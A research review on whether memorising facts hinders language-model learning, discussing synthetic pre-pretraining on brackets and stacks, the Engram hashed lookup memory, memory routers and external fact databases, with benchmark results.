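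A model with 3 billion parameters was trained first on 164 million tokens of this data, then on 98 billion tokens of educational web text. Its final perplexity was 6% lower than that of a model without the first stage, and it reached that model's final perplexity 1.6 times as fast. In another comparison, the grids were better preparation than 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text. The effect on reasoning was less consistent. For models with 1.6 billion parameters, the share of GSM8K word problems solved within 32 attempts rose only from 36.6% to 37.9%. On BigBench-Lite, a varied set of language and reasoning tasks, the score with four attempts rose from 25.9% to 36.5%. A small improvement in programming was not statistically significant.

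Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, reproduced the improvement in perplexity, measuring it at 5.4%. When they drew the embedding table's random initial values from a much narrower range, both kinds of model improved, but the ordinary one improved more and the gap closed. Lee and colleagues had tested a different way of setting the initial weights and found that practice on grids still did better, so the size of the benefit depends on how the initial weights are set in the model used for comparison.

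Stern and colleagues also tested whether the practice was worth the computation it used. When practice and ordinary text shared a fixed amount of computation, the practice never lowered the loss on ordinary text. Even when only 100 million tokens of text were available, repeating that text worked better. When the practice was added without reducing the ordinary text, brackets and grids helped models that then trained on 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but the advantage had disappeared by a billion tokens.

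Results at a larger scale are more favourable. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) briefly trained models of 500 million to 7 billion parameters on interleaved brackets before their main training. The average score on ten benchmarks rose by at least 0.6 points in 9 of 12 combinations of model size and training text. After this practice, a model of 3 billion parameters needed at least 21 billion fewer tokens of later training. Spending the same number of steps on ordinary text made little difference. The benefit appeared only with kinds of practice that also helped models repeat a list of words from much earlier in a text. However, Stern and colleagues point out that the experiment used only one method of setting the initial weights, and a better method might have removed some of the gain.

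### Practice before, during and after pretraining

Practice can also improve a model's abilities without lowering its loss. In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026) trained models of 135 and 360 million parameters on the stack task, then on ordinary text. The practice added only about 1% to the training tokens. They then fine-tuned the models on multi-hop reasoning, which means answering questions by combining facts from passages supplied with each question. On one set of questions, practice raised the smaller model's F1 score, which measures how closely the words of an answer match the reference, by 3.9 points. Its loss on ordinary text was about the same as without practice.

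The improvement appeared in questions where one answer leads to the next, such as finding the birthplace of a book's author, but not consistently in questions that compare or merge separate facts. In a synthetic test, a small network received the links of a ring of ten points in random order and had to identify which point lay up to four steps from a given one. Networks previously trained with stacks became almost perfect at every distance, while those trained only on text still made mistakes at four steps when fine-tuning ended.

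Shinnick and colleagues also tried a queue, where "pop" removes the oldest item instead of the newest. The operations were otherwise identical and the later loss on text was similar, but models that had practised on queues did worse at multi-hop questions than models with no practice. A general head start in training can't explain why stacks helped and queues did not.

To test timing, they inserted the stack practice at different points in the smaller model's pretraining. It helped most at the beginning and less at 25%, 50% or 75% of the way through. After pretraining, it gave no benefit on average, even with the best learning rate they tried. The advantage of early practice remained at every later point they checked, up to 2.7 billion tokens of text.

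Stern and colleagues found that models forget what they practised once they train on ordinary text. This is compatible with Shinnick and colleagues' result, because Stern and colleagues tested the practised tasks themselves, while Shinnick and colleagues tested how well models later learned to answer questions. A model could lose the ability to track brackets or stacks and still have learned language differently because it once had that ability.

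Of these results, the effect of timing comes closest to supporting the trap claim, because models that had already learned from text no longer benefited from the same practice. But Shinnick and colleagues did not vary how many facts the text contained or measure how much the models memorised. Late practice may also have damaged what the models had learned from text. At four steps on the ring test, networks given late practice were less accurate than networks given none. Long training can also make models less adaptable for reasons unrelated to facts. Researchers could separate these explanations by pretraining models on texts with different numbers of arbitrary facts and comparing how much each model benefits from late practice.

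### A lookup table inside the model

The other approach is to give a model a separate place for facts. A transformer normally needs several layers to reconstruct a familiar name. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an example in which a model reads "Diana, Princess of Wales". At the word "Wales", its first two layers represent a country, the fourth a royal title, and only the sixth Diana herself. The researchers, from Peking University and the Chinese company DeepSeek, built a memory called Engram that can look up such phrases directly.

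Suppose a text has just reached "Princess of Wales", with one token per word. Engram first merges variants of the same token, such as words with and without a capital letter. It then takes the last two tokens ("of Wales") and the last three ("Princess of Wales"), and applies eight hash functions to each group. A hash function is a fixed formula that here turns a group of tokens into a row number in a large table. Engram joins the 16 resulting rows, each a list of numbers, into one memory vector. Two different phrases may share a row, but they are unlikely to share all eight.

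The same phrase always retrieves the same rows, even where they don't fit the context. A gate therefore decides how much of the retrieved information to use:

gate = σ(h · k / √d)

Here h is the network's current representation of the text, k is a vector calculated from the memory, and d is the number of entries in each. The network first rescales both vectors to a standard size. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If h and k match well and the number in brackets is 2.5, the gate is 0.92 and nearly all the information passes through. If they conflict and the number is −2.5, the gate is 0.08. The network adds what passes through to its activations and continues as usual.

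Gradient descent trains the table with the rest of the model, so people don't write the entries and can't easily read them. Because the row numbers depend only on the text, a computer can fetch the rows in advance from its ordinary memory. Storing a table with 100 billion parameters this way slowed models by less than 3%.

Cheng and colleagues compared two models that each had 26.7 billion parameters, used 3.8 billion of them per token, and trained on the same 262 billion tokens. The ordinary model had 72 experts (selectable sub-networks). The other had 55 and put the 5.7 billion parameters this saved into Engram. A third model had a much larger memory and 39.5 billion parameters in total.

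| Test | No memory | 5.7 billion in memory | 18.5 billion in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA (facts, many of them obscure) | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| TriviaQA (general trivia) | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 37.8 | 40.8 | 38.4 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 28.3 | 30.7 | 30.6 |

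At equal size, the memory added 3.0 points on MMLU, 5.0 on BBH and 2.4 on MATH. (The paper's abstract gives 3.4 for MMLU, but that is the gain on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the test.) Recall of obscure facts hardly changed, so better factual knowledge is unlikely to explain the gains in reasoning. The larger memory improved factual scores slightly more and raised the score on GSM8K's easier word problems from 60.6 to 62.6, but it did not further improve competition mathematics. Cheng and colleagues think the largest model needed more training.

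### How much memory, and what it does

Cheng and colleagues kept a model's total size and its computation per token fixed, and varied how they divided the spare parameters, those not used for a given token, between experts and memory. A mix of the two worked best. One model had 9.9 billion parameters and used 1 billion per token, which left 8.9 billion to divide. Its loss was 1.7248 with all of them in experts and 1.7109 with about 20% in memory. A smaller model also did best with 20% to 25% in memory. The benefit had disappeared by the time memory took about 60%. The memory is a table that can supply a stored association but can't combine several, so a model with too few experts loses ability that more memory can't replace.

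When Cheng and colleagues switched off the memory in a trained Engram model, the model kept only 29% to 44% of its performance on factual tests but 81% to 93% on reading comprehension, where the text supplies the facts. Merullo and colleagues found a similar contrast when they removed the flattest directions from a model's weights. But the Engram model had always trained with its memory, so some of the drop in performance may come from suddenly losing a component it depended on. Cheng and colleagues therefore draw conclusions only about these two kinds of task, not about reasoning.

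They attribute the gains in reasoning mainly to depth. If a lookup near the start identifies a phrase, the layers that would have assembled it are free for other work. This fits their finding that the representations in layer 5 of the Engram model most resembled those in about layer 12 of the ordinary one. A single memory also worked best at the second layer and less well in deeper layers. *Lngram* (2026), which describes a related memory, also reports that deeper representations form earlier.

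However, the layer comparison used the last tokens of names, so it shows that the model recognised names sooner, but not that it used the remaining layers to reason. Better use of attention may also have contributed. In a test that required finding several items hidden in a long text, a version of the Engram model scored 97.0%, while the ordinary model with the same pretraining loss scored 84.2%.

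Freeing up layers would be useful, but a model that uses its early layers on names is short of layers, which is a different problem from being stuck in a bad minimum. Adding layers might help it just as much. Both models also stopped after the same amount of training, so the comparison can't show whether the ordinary one would eventually have caught up.

The design has since spread to released models. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has Engram in two of its layers, and *NGM* (2026) describes a similar memory in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

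### When lookups interfere

A memory can also supply an association that a problem does not need. In *Memory Is Not Always Needed*, Bi, Chen and colleagues (2026) added an Engram-style memory to two existing models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, and tested them on laboratory procedures and chemistry. With the memory alone, Qwen3-8B put the steps of 43% of procedures in exactly the right order, up from 39%, but Qwen2.5-7B did not improve. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on questions about procedures fell from 60% to 39% when the memory was combined with light fine-tuning.

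The effects also varied within a subject. In chemistry, memory improved results by 4.71 points in one comparison on problems where the original models had reasoned badly, but reduced them by up to 4.45 points on problems where those models had given inconsistent answers. Memory worked best near the end of the network for finding errors and in the middle for answering questions, but models ordered steps best with no memory.

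Bi and colleagues then built a router that uses features of the question to decide whether to switch the memory on. In the three tasks they show, the router did better than switching the memory on for the same number of randomly chosen questions, so the choice of questions mattered. But they tuned the router separately for each task and model, and it might not transfer to new ones.

These results are at most weak evidence for or against the trap claim. The models had already stored their facts in ordinary weights before they received the memory, so any effects of early memorising would have remained. The results do show that fetching facts and reasoning with them can conflict even when the facts have their own store.

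### Facts in a database

Other researchers have tried to stop models from memorising many facts in the first place. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, marked the facts in about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia and copied them into a database of 54.6 million entries. In a sentence about Napoleon's birth, for example, the model learns to request his birth date, and the database inserts it. The training loss leaves the inserted words out:

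loss = −Σ log *p*(token), summed over every token outside the inserted facts

Training doesn't reward the model for predicting the date itself, so it does little to make the model store the date. The model still learns to write the request and to continue the sentence once it has the answer.

A model with 382 million parameters trained in this way scored 31.9% for factual precision when writing biographies, compared with 14.0% for an ordinary model trained on the same text. LLaMA2-7B, which is about 18 times larger, scored 34.0%. The model with the database did about as well as the ordinary one on five tests of general language understanding.

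*Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaced the written requests with the model's own activations. When the model produces a marker that a fact should follow, the system matches its activations at that point to the closest entry in the store and inserts the text filed there. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, a model with 360 million parameters scored 21.2%, against 0.3% for an ordinary one. The model sometimes failed to look things up when it should have, and forcing it to do so before answering raised scores by up to 9.3 points.

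With the store switched off, the score fell to 0.7%. That doesn't prove the model had memorised less than usual, because the ordinary model answered almost no questions correctly either. A test of completing factual statements is more informative. The ordinary model completed 46.3% correctly, while the new model completed 47.4% with its store and 27.4% without it. The new model had therefore memorised fewer facts of this kind, but still a substantial number.

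This is a more direct test of the trap claim than Engram, because Engram's table is itself a form of memorising. If storing facts held back a model's other learning, these models should have become better at other things. But Feldman and colleagues found that general language understanding was about the same as in ordinary models. The evidence against the claim is weak, though, because the models were very small, the tests required little extended reasoning, and Zhao and colleagues did not study multi-hop reasoning.

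The case for storing facts externally doesn't depend on memorised knowledge trapping training. *KARLA* (2026), which trains a model to answer from an existing database, cites a storage limit of about 2 bits per parameter and theoretical work showing that looking facts up is better than memorising them when capacity is scarce.

### Better training or escape from a trap

A model can do better than an ordinarily trained one because it started from better weights, learned faster or had more layers free, and ordinary training could be slow or wasteful without being trapped. Demonstrating a trap would take two findings, and none of these experiments produced both. Ordinary training would have to fall short even after it had stopped improving, and the shortfall would have to grow with the amount the model had memorised.

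*Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining* (2026) varies the share of plain facts in the training text. Models learned about relationships between people from plain statements, from worked examples that followed several relationships in a row, or from a mixture of the two. They then had to follow new chains, each including at least one relationship that the worked examples had left out. Mixtures worked better than either kind of text alone, and the best mixture for four-step chains had a larger share of plain facts than the best mixture for chains of two or three steps.

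More facts therefore helped with longer reasoning up to a point, partly because the new questions required them. Beyond that point accuracy fell, possibly because a larger share of facts left a smaller share of worked examples to practise on. Adding unrelated facts while keeping the number of worked examples fixed would show whether memorising facts is itself harmful.
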